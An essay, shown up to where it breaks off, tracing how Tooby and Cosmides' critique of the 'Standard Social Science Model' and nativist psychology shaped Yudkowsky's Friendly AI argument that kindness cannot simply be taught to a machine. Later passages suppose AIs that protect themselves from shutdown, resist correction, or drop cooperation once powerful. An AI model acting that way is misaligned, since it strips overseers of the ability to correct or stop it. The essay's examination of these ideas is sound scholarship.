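# The attack on the "Standard Social Science Model" and the claim that an AI cannot be raised to be good

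## Nativism, the blank slate and the idea of bringing up a machine

The Standard Social Science Model, or SSSM, is the theory that the human mind starts out nearly formless and culture supplies almost all of its organised content. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave it that name in 1992. They wanted to overthrow the theory, and thought that most of the social sciences rested on it. Scholars still dispute whether anyone held it in the form they described. Within about ten years the attack had reached a handful of writers who worried about what very capable AI systems would do, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned it into an argument about machines. He thought that people who expected to make an AI good by raising it well had missed a step, because teaching works only on a mind built to respond to it, and the hard part is building a mind that responds that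 way.

Both arguments stem from an old disagreement about where the contents of a mind come from. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the philosopher Mark Cain defines a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it is there at the start, or develops from what is there at the start without outside input. An empiricist thinks people acquire it through experience, mostly by learning.

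The blank slate is the strongest form of empiricism, in which the mind starts without content and experience supplies all of it. The idea is usually attributed to John Locke, although his own image, in 1690, was "white paper void of all characters". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2006) explains in *The Blank Slate*, an essay based on his book of the same title, that the idea had political uses from the beginning. If every mind starts out blank, no king inherits special wisdom and no slave is naturally inferior. The empiricist slogan was that nothing is in the intellect which was not first in the senses. Leibniz replied that the intellect itself is an exception. Pinker makes the reply more bluntly, writing that "blank slates don't do anything."

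### Two kinds of nativism

That reply supports less than it may seem to. If a child and a stone spend three years in the same kitchen, among people who talk all day, only the child will learn to talk. Something in the child explains the difference, and the child can't have learned all of it, because learning anything requires some ability to learn. Nearly everyone accepts this view, called minimal nativism, that any learner needs some built-in structure in order to learn. The behaviourists tried harder than most psychologists to do without inborn ideas, but even they explained behaviour through histories of reward and punishment, and so had to assume an animal that responds to them. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* quotes W. V. Quine's remark that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

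Content-specific nativism is the much stronger claim that the mind has many inborn mechanisms, each devoted to one subject such as mates, language or cooperation. The clearest examples come from animals, since researchers may not run isolation experiments on children. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a specialist in animal behaviour, reared squirrels apart from other squirrels and gave them nothing solid to handle. When he later gave them nuts on a bare floor, they went through the whole burying routine, trying to dig and then making the motions of covering the nut and patting down earth. General-purpose learning, which works the same way whatever the subject, could hardly have produced this, because the squirrels had met nothing to learn it from.

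For human beings the argument has to be more indirect. Nativists look for things children know that a general-purpose learner could not have learned from the children's limited experience, and they call this reasoning the poverty of the stimulus. Margolis and Laurence cite English-speaking children who go through a phase of asking questions like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" The adults around them don't talk like that. Yet the children put the extra word only in certain places, and the same pattern appears in the grammar of German, Irish and Chamorro, which these children have never heard. It looks as if the pattern comes from the children, who are trying out an option that human languages leave open. This is suggestive, but the question remains open. Cain contrasts such arguments with the work of Michael Tomasello, who explains language learning by the abilities to spot patterns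 and to share intentions with other people, neither of which evolved for language.

It is easy to move from minimal to content-specific nativism without noticing. In his Yale lectures, *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, Pinker (1999) pointed out that a parrot and a child can both learn something from hearing speech, but only the child learns to produce an unlimited number of new sentences. By itself, the comparison shows only that the child's brain has something the parrot's lacks. Pinker went on to describe this as an algorithm for learning vocabulary and grammar. He may well be right, but that claim needs the other kind of evidence, as in the Cookie Monster case.

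Margolis and Laurence treat the dispute as one of degree. At one end, a few general-purpose systems account for everything a person comes to know, and the variety in that knowledge comes from the environment. At the other end, the variety comes largely from a great many specialised systems. A theorist can take any position in between, and different positions on different subjects, so someone who believes in an inborn grammar need not believe in an inborn sense of fairness. Much current work falls in between. Cain describes the psychologist Susan Carey's theory, which has three inborn "core" systems (for objects, for beings with minds and for number) and leaves a great deal to learning. Elizabeth Spelke, another developmental psychologist, counts six, including one for beings that share experiences and form bonds. That system is the closest to kindness on either list, though the two are still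 quite different.

Nativism is compatible with learning, though it is often misunderstood as opposed to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* reports an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on a laboratory-raised monkey that showed no fear of snakes. After it watched another monkey react to a snake with fear, it became afraid of snakes too. When it watched another monkey show fear of flowers, it did not become afraid of flowers. The monkey had to learn its fear of snakes, but something already in it determined which fears it would learn. Yudkowsky similarly claims that what a machine learns from its upbringing depends on what is already in the machine.

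### Evolutionary psychology and *The Blank Slate*

Evolutionary psychology here means the school that Tooby and Cosmides did much to found after they moved from Harvard to the University of California, Santa Barbara, rather than any psychology that draws on evolutionary biology. Its members hold that the mind is a large collection of specialised mechanisms, often called modules, each of which evolved because it solved a problem that hunter-gatherers kept meeting, such as choosing a mate, telling kin from strangers or catching cheats. They reason from the ancestral problem to the mechanism that would have solved it, then test living people for signs of that mechanism. With Jerome Barkow, an anthropologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, Tooby and Cosmides edited *The Adapted Mind* (1992), which contained their case against the SSSM and made the school widely known. Their nativism is among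 the most content-specific forms of nativism. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) list "mother", "cheater", "free-rider", "snake" and "friend" among the concepts they take to be inborn, and add that there may be thousands more.

Pinker brought the argument to a general audience. In the 1999 lectures he credited Tooby and Cosmides with the name SSSM and called the model a modern secular religion with three articles of faith: the blank slate, the noble savage (people are good until society spoils them) and the ghost in the machine (the mind is separate from the body). Already a best-selling author, he organised his 2002 book *The Blank Slate* around the same three doctrines. Its title gave readers outside psychology a name far easier to remember than "Standard Social Science Model". The book won the William James Book Award from the American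 Psychological Association's Society for General Psychology, and Tooby and Cosmides later recommended it, alongside their own chapter, as an analysis of the SSSM.

The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books found several possible claims in Pinker's statement that history and culture "can be grounded in psychology", and psychology in turn in genes and evolution. It might mean that genes build the neurons that make up the minds that make culture, which nobody denies. It might mean that genes give minds particular thoughts, or that natural selection put those thoughts there because ancestors who had them left more children. The reviewer says Pinker argues for the strong versions and falls back on the weak one whenever a reader hesitates. "One can say no to Locke without saying yes to Pinker," the reviewer concludes. Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, were both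 committed nativists with deep reservations about Darwinian psychology. The reviewer's conclusion seems right, and it applies beyond Pinker, since anyone who borrows from this literature needs to say which nativism they are borrowing.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of bringing up a machine is older than this debate. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game. In this game, a machine tries to pass for a human being in conversation. Turing also had to explain how anyone could write a program good enough to play, which he guessed would take up about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits a day himself, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might manage it if none of their work had to be thrown away.

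Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. How much time this saves depends on how much a child's mind contains before its education starts. Turing compared the child's brain to a notebook fresh from the stationer's: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He presented this as a guess. He began the comparison with "presumably", and then said he hoped there was so little mechanism that programmers could easily imitate it. BrainFacts' *Turings Brain* quotes an earlier paper in which he attributed the difference between French and English speakers to training, and supposed that the function of large parts of the cortex is "largely indeterminate" in infancy.

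Turing more or less believed in the blank slate for most of the brain, but his scheme for teaching a machine depended on built-in responses. To teach by reward and punishment, the designer had to build the machine so that a punishment signal made whatever came just before it less likely to happen again. Otherwise the signal would have no effect. Rewards and punishments also carry very little information (he imagined a child trying to recite a poem by guesswork, with a blow for every wrong guess), so he wanted a second channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders. The programmer had to build in the response to orders too, before any teaching began. When the machine classes an order as "well-established", it automatically carries it out. For example, if the teacher says to do the homework and the machine treats everything the teacher says as true, it starts the homework.

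Turing left open how much else the programmer would have to supply. He wrote that opinions might vary between making the child machine as simple as possible and building in a complete system of logical inference. He expected the first attempts to fail, and thought that experimenters would have to try one child machine after another, keeping the changes that helped and using their own judgement in place of natural selection. He also warned that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

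All of this concerned competence. Turing wanted a machine that could carry on a conversation, and his proposal does not consider whether an educated machine would be kind. His one worry about school was that the other children would make fun of it. But it is a short step to the moral argument that if education can turn a simple program into an adult mind, then surely a good education can turn it into a good one.

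### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky and his colleagues set out to block that step. He is a self-taught American writer who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "singularity" is the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and history becomes hard to predict. A great deal would then depend on the machines' goals, and from about 2001 Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for an AI designed to be benevolent. His case for design, including his later argument about kind parents, allows that experience shapes a mind, but concerns what has to be in place before experience can shape it in the direction the teacher intends.

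Turing's punishment signal is a small example of this, because somebody had to make the machine react to it. Human parents do not have to design whatever makes a child respond to affection or a scolding. Minimal nativism is enough to show that an AI needs some counterpart, but how hard that counterpart is to build depends partly on how much structure is inborn in people. Copying human kindness would take a programmer a long time if it rests on many specialised mechanisms, but if it comes mostly from general-purpose learning in human company, something like Turing's hope becomes plausible again.

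Did the 1992 polemic shape Yudkowsky's claim about AI, or did it only give him terms for something he would have said anyway? And if Tooby and Cosmides were unfair to the social scientists they attacked, does the claim about AI fail too?

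## Tooby and Cosmides' 1992 case against the "Standard Social Science Model"

The argument that gave the SSSM its name fills the first chapter of *The Adapted Mind*, which runs to nearly 120 pages with its references. In the volume's introduction, *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) say their first aim is to present a new field to a wider scientific audience. In the first chapter, Tooby and Cosmides had to persuade that audience that the old approach needed replacing.

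In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides argue that the social sciences stayed isolated while the natural sciences connected with one another over several centuries. Chemists learned to make urea, a product of living bodies, and Darwin explained how organisms came to look designed. Anthropologists and sociologists mostly stayed out of this, some on principle. The American anthropologist Robert Lowie declared in 1917 that only culture could explain culture. Tooby and Cosmides think the social sciences lost a century of progress as a result, and they blame a shared theory of the mind that made the isolation look reasonable. On this theory, biology supplies only an empty vessel, so a student of marriage or religion doesn't need biology.

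### From identical infants to a science of learning

Tooby and Cosmides reconstruct the Standard Social Science Model as a chain of ten steps and try to make it persuasive. It begins with a claim they accept themselves, the psychic unity of humankind. Babies start out the same everywhere, in the sense that a baby moved from one people to another grows up to speak and act like the people who raise it. Genetic differences between peoples therefore can't explain why their customs differ. Adults, however, differ enormously from place to place. Social scientists concluded that human nature could not be the cause of adult minds or of the societies adults live in, because human nature is constant and a constant can't explain a variable.

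The next step in the chain is that an adult's mind comes from other people. A newborn can't talk, bargain or hold a grudge. It lacks nearly everything that makes up adult mental life, so it must get these things from outside, and the people around it already have them. In support of this, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz imagined people who grew up without any culture and concluded that they would be "mental basket cases". The influence also seems to run only from the group to the individual. An English speaker, for example, learned English as a child and did not invent or choose it.

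If individuals contribute so little, then culture is the thing to study. Culture is intricately ordered, and since individuals only received that order, its source must lie in processes at the level of the group. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, applied this reasoning even to sexual jealousy and a father's love, which he attributed to social conditions. This reasoning reduces human nature to a capacity for culture and leaves psychologists only learning to study, since that is how individuals acquire culture. The learning has to be general-purpose, because a mechanism specialized for particular content would put something into culture that had not come from culture.

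By Tooby and Cosmides' definition, someone can accept a good deal of inborn mental machinery and still hold the SSSM, provided the machinery works the same way on every subject. They quote Geertz's dismissal of the blank slate as a view that no serious person held, and reply that he had only replaced it with a general-purpose computer that has no programs until culture installs some.

They admit that the sketch is rough. Covering so many schools so quickly did "violence" to real differences among hundreds of carefully developed systems of thought. It also left out the qualifications that scholars attach to their views, and dissenting groups in sociology, anthropology, economics and other fields. Within psychology they exempt several areas, including perception and the study of language. They say that they quote named scholars to illustrate a larger system, without claiming to give anyone's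 full position.

This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the argument hard to check. A critic who shows that a particular anthropologist rejected half of the ten steps has not refuted them, since they never promised that any one person held all ten. For the same reason it is hard to say whom they have refuted. (Whether they quoted Durkheim and Geertz fairly is a dispute of its own.)

### Teeth, breasts and what newborns lack

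Their simplest objection is that children don't necessarily learn everything they lack at birth. Newborns lack teeth and breasts, and nobody thinks children acquire these from adults. Bodies grow new parts on a schedule that runs for years after birth, and there is no obvious reason why minds should not do the same. An ability that appears at age four might be learned or might simply mature, and we can't tell which from the child's age.

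Tooby and Cosmides think pregnancy sickness is probably an evolved defence that keeps a woman from eating plant toxins when they could do the most harm to the embryo. Yet newborns don't have it, and neither do men or women who have never been pregnant. A trait can therefore be part of a species' evolved design even if it never appears in half of its members.

The point is sound, but it only removes one reason for thinking that adult minds come from culture. It doesn't give a reason to think that they come from anywhere else. The example of teeth doesn't show whether a sense of fairness matures or comes from teaching, so that still has to be investigated directly.

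### Why nature and nurture are not shares of a total

Tooby and Cosmides argue that every trait of an individual needs both genes and an environment, and that a change in either can change the trait. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask how much of a trait each supplied, and they reject the common idea that the more biology or upbringing explains, the less the other does.

Asking why two people differ does make sense, but it is a separate question, and confusing the two has caused a lot of trouble. In 1925 John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, boasted that he could take any one of a dozen healthy infants at random and train it to be a doctor, a lawyer or a thief. Social scientists took this to mean that people are the products of their societies. The anthropologist Donald Brown, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, noticed that Watson could be right even if every infant had a great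 many highly specific inborn mechanisms. If all twelve have the same ones, their training can explain why one became a doctor and another a thief, but the mechanisms can't. So the fact that upbringing can make similar learners turn out differently is no evidence that they were born with few such mechanisms.

They also ask why surroundings have the effects that they do. Royal jelly turns a honeybee larva into a queen but does not do this to a human baby. Nest temperature determines the sex of an alligator but has no such effect on people. The jelly is the same for the bee and the baby, so the difference must lie in how each develops. Becoming a queen is a conditional response, a trait that develops only when the environment gives a certain cue, and the cue works only on a creature built to respond to it. They add that genetic engineers could, in principle, produce larvae that turned into workers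 if and only if someone recited Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" to them.

Yudkowsky makes roughly the same claim about AI, with a kind upbringing in place of the royal jelly and a machine in place of the larva.

Tooby and Cosmides explain how such responses evolve by describing a pool table with three cushions that wobble unpredictably and one that is steady. In each generation, genes set the direction of the shot, and only genes that produce successful shots are passed on. After enough generations, all the shots bounce off the steady cushion. Selection has determined which part of the table affects the outcome, though the genes did not make the cushion. In the same way, Tooby and Cosmides argue, a child's development relies on whatever was dependable in its ancestors' surroundings, including other people, since mothers, language and social groups were present in every generation.

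The same reasoning undermines the step from "everyone starts out the same" to "human nature can't explain the differences". Tooby and Cosmides imagine aliens replacing every person on earth with an identical jukebox that holds thousands of songs and chooses among them by place, date and time. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song and all those in Beijing another. A jukebox moved from Rio to Beijing would start playing Beijing's song, as if it had picked up the local fashion, though no jukebox had learned anything from any other. They call such patterns evoked culture, and suggest that different attitudes to sharing among hunter-gatherers may be an example. They concede that the jukebox is unrealistic, the opposite extreme from the view they are attacking, since people obviously do learn from one another. But it shows that a difference between groups isn't by itself evidence of learning.

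If the environment affects behaviour only through responses people already have, anyone who explains behaviour by the environment should describe those responses. Tooby and Cosmides use this to divide environmentalists, by which they mean people who explain behaviour by upbringing and circumstance, into coherent and incoherent ones. A coherent environmentalist describes the evolved mechanism, the features of the environment it responds to, and the result. An incoherent environmentalist might say that people are violent because their culture taught them to be, without mentioning what in people makes them teachable.

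B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, passes this test because he proposed inborn mechanisms of conditioning. His opponent Noam Chomsky also passes, because the inborn language faculty he proposed needs a community of speakers to produce a language. Tooby and Cosmides call themselves environmentalists in this sense and consider every coherent environmentalist a nativist. They are equally critical of incoherent nativists, who attribute behaviour to evolution without describing a mechanism that would produce it.

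If even Skinner posits evolved mechanisms, then every party worth arguing with accepts minimal nativism. Tooby and Cosmides say so, and credit the point to the anthropologist Donald Symons. The remaining dispute is about content-specific nativism. Neither the honeybee argument nor the core of Yudkowsky's claim settles it, because Skinner could have accepted both.

### Why a general-purpose mind would fail

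Tooby and Cosmides need a further argument to get from minimal to content-specific nativism, and most of their case rests on it. They claim that a mind made only of general-purpose mechanisms could not see, learn a language, choose a mate or do much else that people do, and that it could not have evolved. They say that six fields had converged on this conclusion: artificial intelligence, cognitive psychology, developmental psychology, evolutionary biology, linguistics and philosophy.

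Tooby and Cosmides think a mind needs built-in structure to be usefully flexible: "Evolved structure does not constrain; it creates or enables." They distinguish the flexibility of clay, which can take any shape, from that of a hunter who changes plans suitably when the weather turns. They think the idea that a mind with less built into it would be freer and more adaptable confuses the two. The hunter's kind is much harder to achieve, because most of the things an animal could do would kill it within weeks. It requires a goal, a way to work out which action will reach the goal in the present circumstances, and the ability to carry out that action.

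Working out which action to take is hard because of combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities multiplies with each further choice. Tooby and Cosmides ask the reader to imagine someone who can do any one of 100 things each minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. There are 10,000 possible sequences over two minutes, a million over three, and a trillion over six. Over an hour there are 100⁶⁰, or a one followed by 120 zeros.

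The calculation is correct. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 17 minutes to check all the six-minute ones, so deciding what to do would take longer than doing it. Planning nine minutes ahead would take about 32 years.

Nobody chooses like this. A mind has to rule out almost all of the possibilities without examining them, and Tooby and Cosmides believe it does so mostly with built-in knowledge of particular subjects. A frog's retina, for instance, contains a bug detector, which can be simple because insects resemble one another in ways that objects in general do not. The wider the range of problems a mechanism has to handle, the less it can assume about any of them, and a perfectly general mechanism could assume only what is true of every situation. They add that a mind with specialised mechanisms can have all the useful general ones as well, so it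 loses nothing by specialising. The arithmetic shows that a mind needs shortcuts, but it does not settle whether they have to be inborn and each devoted to one subject.

The same difficulty arises in learning. When a child hears the word "cup", the speaker might mean the handle, the porcelain, a cup of tea or that particular cup. According to the psychologist Ellen Markman, children assume that a new word refers to a whole object and to other objects of the same type. They can hardly have learned this from the language, since they need an assumption like it before they can start learning the language.

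Tooby and Cosmides call structures of this kind frames, a term they take from AI. A frame sorts a situation into kinds of thing, with expectations about how each kind behaves and what would count as success. Someone who looks at a football match through the frame for physical objects sees solid bodies that can't pass through one another. Through the frame for coalitions, the same person sees two teams, each trying to stop the other from getting what it wants. Tooby and Cosmides use "the frame problem" to mean that systems without enough of the right frames keep failing at real tasks. AI researchers first used the term for the narrower problem of getting a program that reasons by logic to know what an action leaves unchanged, for example that painting a block doesn't move it. A learner needs frames to make sense of experience, so its first frames can't come from experience and have to come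 from the way it is built.

### What the argument took from AI

Tooby and Cosmides thought AI research was especially good evidence for this, because AI researchers' theories had to run on a computer. An anthropologist could say that children learn their culture without explaining how, but a programmer had to specify every step and then see whether the program worked. Vision, moving objects and even tying shoelaces turned out to be very hard to program. Researchers had to build in substantial knowledge of the world just to get a program to move a few blocks around. Tooby and Cosmides also cite the task of identifying and picking up soda cans in MIT's AI laboratory, which they say was artificially simple but still too hard for a system with as few frames as the SSSM allowed.

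They applied this lesson to machines as well as people. A programmer can give an AI system the frames it needs, but only natural selection can give them to living things. They also recommended that anthropologists use "electronic minds" as a point of comparison. Geertz had gone to Bali and written about how its people differed from Americans. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that if he had compared both peoples with a computer, he might have seen how much had to be in place before either could be recognisably human. He might also have noticed that he and the Balinese fighting cocks shared frames for space, motion, pain and hunger that no computer had.

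The case against the SSSM drew on AI about a decade before writers on Friendly AI drew on that case. Those who later cited the chapter as psychology's verdict on general-purpose learning were partly citing their own field's experience. They were also relying on what programs could not do around 1990, which is evidence that can go out of date.

Connectionism is the study of networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Today's language models are networks of this general kind. Tooby and Cosmides did not expect connectionism to remove the need for content-specific structure. They saw it as the latest in a series of technologies, from wax tablets to telephone exchanges and holograms, that had encouraged people to believe in general-purpose minds. The need for content-specific structure was a matter of logic, they wrote, and would reappear with each new technology.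 As evidence they cited Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who had argued that the connectionist models of the time could not account for how children learn the English past tense.

A learner has to be able to tell success from failure, and Tooby and Cosmides argue that no general sign of success exists. Judging distances well and avoiding incest have little in common except that both helped our ancestors leave descendants, and nobody can observe that effect while deciding what to do. They give the example of people who grow up together from early childhood and later feel no sexual interest in each other, even when they are unrelated and merely shared a nursery on an Israeli kibbutz. Tooby and Cosmides favour the explanation that an evolved mechanism treats growing up together as a sign of kinship. A child could not have learned this rule by trial and error, because it never sees how the sign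 relates to the harm that inbreeding does.

Tooby and Cosmides conclude that general-purpose learning can't solve any problem of motivation. This is probably the chapter's most important claim for AI. However capable a learner is, something other than its ability to learn has to determine what it counts as doing well. Their further claim, that every recurring task with its own standard of success needs at least one separate mechanism, is much less secure. Turing's child machine had a single punishment signal, and the teacher supplied the standard case by case. Tooby and Cosmides argue that this wouldn't work for people, because a child whose wants came entirely from others would be easy to exploit, even by its own parents and siblings, and selection would have weeded out such children. Machines don't have to evolve, so the part of their objection about what could have evolved doesn't carry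 over to AI. That leaves the part about what a general-purpose system can do.

### The Integrated Causal Model

Tooby and Cosmides propose instead the Integrated Causal Model, in which minds shape culture as well as being shaped by it. According to the model, specialised evolved mechanisms in the mind generate some of the content of culture. Other people use their own mechanisms to adopt or change that content, and it spreads through a population in ways that also depend on the population's history, economy and surroundings.

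Tooby and Cosmides divide what anthropologists had called culture into three parts. The first, which they call metaculture, is common to people everywhere because the same mechanisms respond to the same features of human life. It includes anger at a deliberate injury and grief at a loss. The second is evoked by local conditions, as in the jukebox example. The third consists of ideas that people pick up from one another, which is culture in the ordinary sense. Even here they think learning depends mostly on the learner. Other people are usually just going about their business, so the child has to infer their ideas from their behaviour, and it can do this only because it already has so much in common with them.

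The model also allows for general-purpose mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides say these work better when specialised mechanisms have first picked out what matters in a situation. They agree with the psychologist William James, who held a century earlier that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts.

Psychic unity is the only part of the SSSM that Tooby and Cosmides keep unaltered, but they give a new reason for it. A complex mechanism depends on hundreds or thousands of genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If those genes varied much from person to person, a child would inherit parts that didn't fit together, like a car engine assembled from a Honda and a Toyota. The complex parts of the mind must therefore be nearly the same in everyone, though superficial features can vary. Tooby and Cosmides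 also use this argument to answer the fear that nativism leads to racism, since what all people share can't explain differences between groups. They think this fear did more than any evidence to keep the SSSM in place.

Tooby and Cosmides' own model was mostly a plan for future research. They thought the mind contained hundreds or thousands of mechanisms, and wrote that scientists knew almost nothing about how these worked in detail and were decades away from a good model of the whole. Even a programmer who accepted everything in the chapter would have found no design in it for giving a machine whatever lets children respond to a good upbringing.

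## How the 1992 argument entered writing on AI risk, 2001 to 2008

In June 2001, the Singularity Institute released Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky (2001) quoted the chapter by Tooby and Cosmides in the main text, recommended it in the reading list, and gave it its own entry in the glossary. "I did not understand evolution until I read this article," he wrote, and added that it came very close to perfect.

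This shows that Yudkowsky had read Tooby and Cosmides, but not how much his views on AI owed to them. Writers can cite works they admire but don't rely on, or borrow terms and change their meaning. An argument that would fail if the source were wrong is much better evidence of influence. Yudkowsky's work between 2001 and 2008 contains examples of each.

The ideas Yudkowsky credited to Tooby and Cosmides in 2001 come from their account of evolution rather than their attack on the social sciences. One is that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary adding machine that reproduces more successfully when it produces the number 67. Its ancestors acquired reflexes one mutation at a time: add 4 to 63, add 5 to 62, add 7 to 60. When the machine meets 61, it adds 8 and gets 69, because it has only reflexes for particular numbers,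 not a goal of reaching 67, and it hasn't yet acquired a useful reflex for 61.

The other idea is the complex functional adaptation, a trait made of several parts that work only in combination, such as an eye. Evolution builds these traits slowly, because each improvement must build on something already in place. Yudkowsky concluded that human instincts, being complex adaptations, won't appear in a program's source code unless somebody puts them there, and he applied this rule throughout the document.

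### Punching an AI in the nose

If someone punches a man in the nose, his blood races and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. Yudkowsky writes that a young AI that was punched would notice that something unexpected and bad had happened, turn its attention to it, and do nothing more until it had thought it over.

An AI with no experience of people would probably decide not to stand in that spot again, because its position is the only cause of the punch that it directly controls. An AI that knew more would realise that the attacker had aimed at its nose, so moving would not help, and would start to wonder why the attacker did it. It might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer had explained that it should not, the AI might ask the attacker to please stop wanting this to happen.

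The AI would even have trouble recognising an attack. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that it now has too little memory to predict traffic jams properly. But it has no particular reason to think the attacker is hostile to *it*, rather than to its memory or the flow of traffic, because it was not born seeing the world as divided into persons, including itself.

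To invent retaliation from nothing, the AI would need the idea of an opponent, which it might get from playing chess. It would also have to work out that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then it might decide not to retaliate, since bystanders who saw a machine strike a human would probably want to destroy the machine.

People have an instinct for retaliation because evolution could not have given them the reasoning behind it. As far as anyone knows, genes don't store arguments, and the instinct appeared long before general intelligence did. Brains are also slow. Yudkowsky puts neurons at about 200 steps a second, against two billion for a computer processor, so a person needs to have the response ready in advance. An AI can repeat the reasoning each time in almost no time. This was his answer to people who kept telling him that an AI would build some human instinct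 into itself because the instinct was useful. The instinct would save perhaps a millisecond, and it would also trigger retaliation when that was a bad idea by the AI's own standards.

He wrote that he wanted to convey "the sense of a blank slate, of starting from scratch". His approval of that phrase is odd for an admirer of Tooby and Cosmides, but it is consistent with their argument. They held that people have inborn motives because natural selection gave them to our ancestors. An AI has no such ancestors, so by the same reasoning it starts without those motives.

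The argument works well for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, a program that people design and write, but less well for a program that picks up human behaviour from records of it. He did consider the second possibility, assuming that an advanced AI would have read large parts of the internet and come across thousands of hints that people punch back. In a footnote he added that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but he thought it might equally well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. He treated such behaviour as a dangerous malfunction and returned to discussing the AI that reasons from its goals.

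### Selfishness as an addition

Yudkowsky regarded the blank slate as good news, because selfishness is missing from it too. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced creatures whose goals centre on themselves. People's goals have much the same form, but "I" refers to a different person in each case. An AI's goals would not centre on itself unless someone designed them that way. He expected such an AI to turn round to see what is behind it when someone points at it and says "Look at that!", and to reply "The welfare of what?" when someone asks about its own welfare.

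Yudkowsky rejected science fiction's usual assumption that a well-behaved AI was suppressing its selfishness and might one day stop. He agreed that nobody could keep a selfish mind enslaved for long, especially one that could rewrite its own code. But he thought an AI would not be selfish by default, because a self-centred goal system is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". He called the lack of such a system the foundation stone of Friendly AI.

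Yudkowsky made the same case about self-serving beliefs. Suppose several equally able people want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. One admits that he wants the perks. Another lies about her abilities, and the others can tell. The candidate who does best is the one who honestly but wrongly believes he would be a far better chief than the others. Over many generations, selection favours people who make this mistake. An AI has no such history, and Yudkowsky thought it no more likely to slant its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a tadpole. Some people objected that programmers could only create AI by a process of evolution, which would bring back the human instincts. He replied that this would happen only if the programmers reproduced the conditions that had favoured those instincts. For self-serving beliefs, these would include politics, lying, and facial expressions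 that reveal lies.

This removes one reason to fear an AI, but an AI that starts as a blank slate also lacks kindness. In Yudkowsky's own example, an AI that controls traffic and has no goal except keeping it moving may start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would do this without hostility, because it had never considered that running them over is bad.

An AI could also protect itself without having an instinct to do so. Yudkowsky describes one that breaks a toe while crossing a room and decides to keep its weight off the toe, because a worse break would stop it crossing other rooms. The same reasoning could lead an AI to protect itself from people who wanted to switch it off. Yudkowsky used evolutionary biology to argue that an AI will have no selfish instincts, but even if he was right, that is only weak evidence that it will be safe.

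### What the programmers would have to teach

Yudkowsky divided the task of making an AI Friendly into three problems: getting it to make the right decisions (content), making it able to learn which decisions are right (acquisition), and making it want to learn this (structure). He thought acquisition was probably the hardest, but that anyone with an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved it. That left structure as the problem specific to Friendly AI.

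He compared this with human memory. Genes contain a limited plan for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, and the hippocampus then records a lifetime of them. Similarly, programmers would build a limited structure through which an AI could acquire a great deal of moral knowledge. If the structure was good enough, they might only need to answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary cases, and even a teacher who relied on gut feeling might succeed. He stressed "might" because the AI would still need some idea at the start of which lessons to absorb.

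In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer tells the AI "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. From such corrections the AI can learn that what its teachers type may differ from what they mean. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat everything its teachers said about Friendliness as evidence, and to allow that the teachers could be wrong. This would give it a reason to accept corrections that an AI would have reason to resist if it took its first instructions as final.

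Another example comes from the film *Terminator 2*. In the version shown in cinemas, a robot becomes more human simply by spending time with people. In footage cut from that version, a boy first flips a switch on the robot's chip to let it learn, then tells it to learn human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the cut improved the film but made its explanation of the robot's change worse.

He also discussed whether people should treat AIs well so that the AIs will treat them well. Any intelligent agent living among rough equals will see that cooperation is useful, he argued, even if its ultimate goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. But it will cooperate only as long as this is useful, and an AI that becomes much more powerful than people will no longer need them. Human friends often stay loyal after loyalty stops benefiting them, because people evolved to form such attachments. Somebody would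 have to build this into an AI, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why "be kind to those who were kind to you" should be easier to build than "be kind". He returned to the subject in a 2008 essay on kind parents.

Most of this argument needs only minimal nativism. A robot with its learning switched off won't learn from good company, however many inborn mechanisms people have. Tooby and Cosmides matter more to his estimate of how hard the structure would be to build. He thought the moral questions people argue about were the easy part, "the icing on the cake", and the hard part was copying the mental machinery they use when they argue, which nobody notices because everybody has it. Tooby and Cosmides claim that people have a great deal of this machinery. If they are wrong, there may be much less to copy.

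### Human nature as a target

An AI learning what is right also needs a source to learn from, and Yudkowsky did not want it to end up with its programmers' personal opinions. He described the human mind as having a bottom layer of complex adaptations that nearly everyone shares. Above this are abilities and emotions that vary in strength from person to person, and above those are the beliefs and memories that make up a personality. He thought the AI's morality should rest on the lower layers and take nothing from any programmer's personality.

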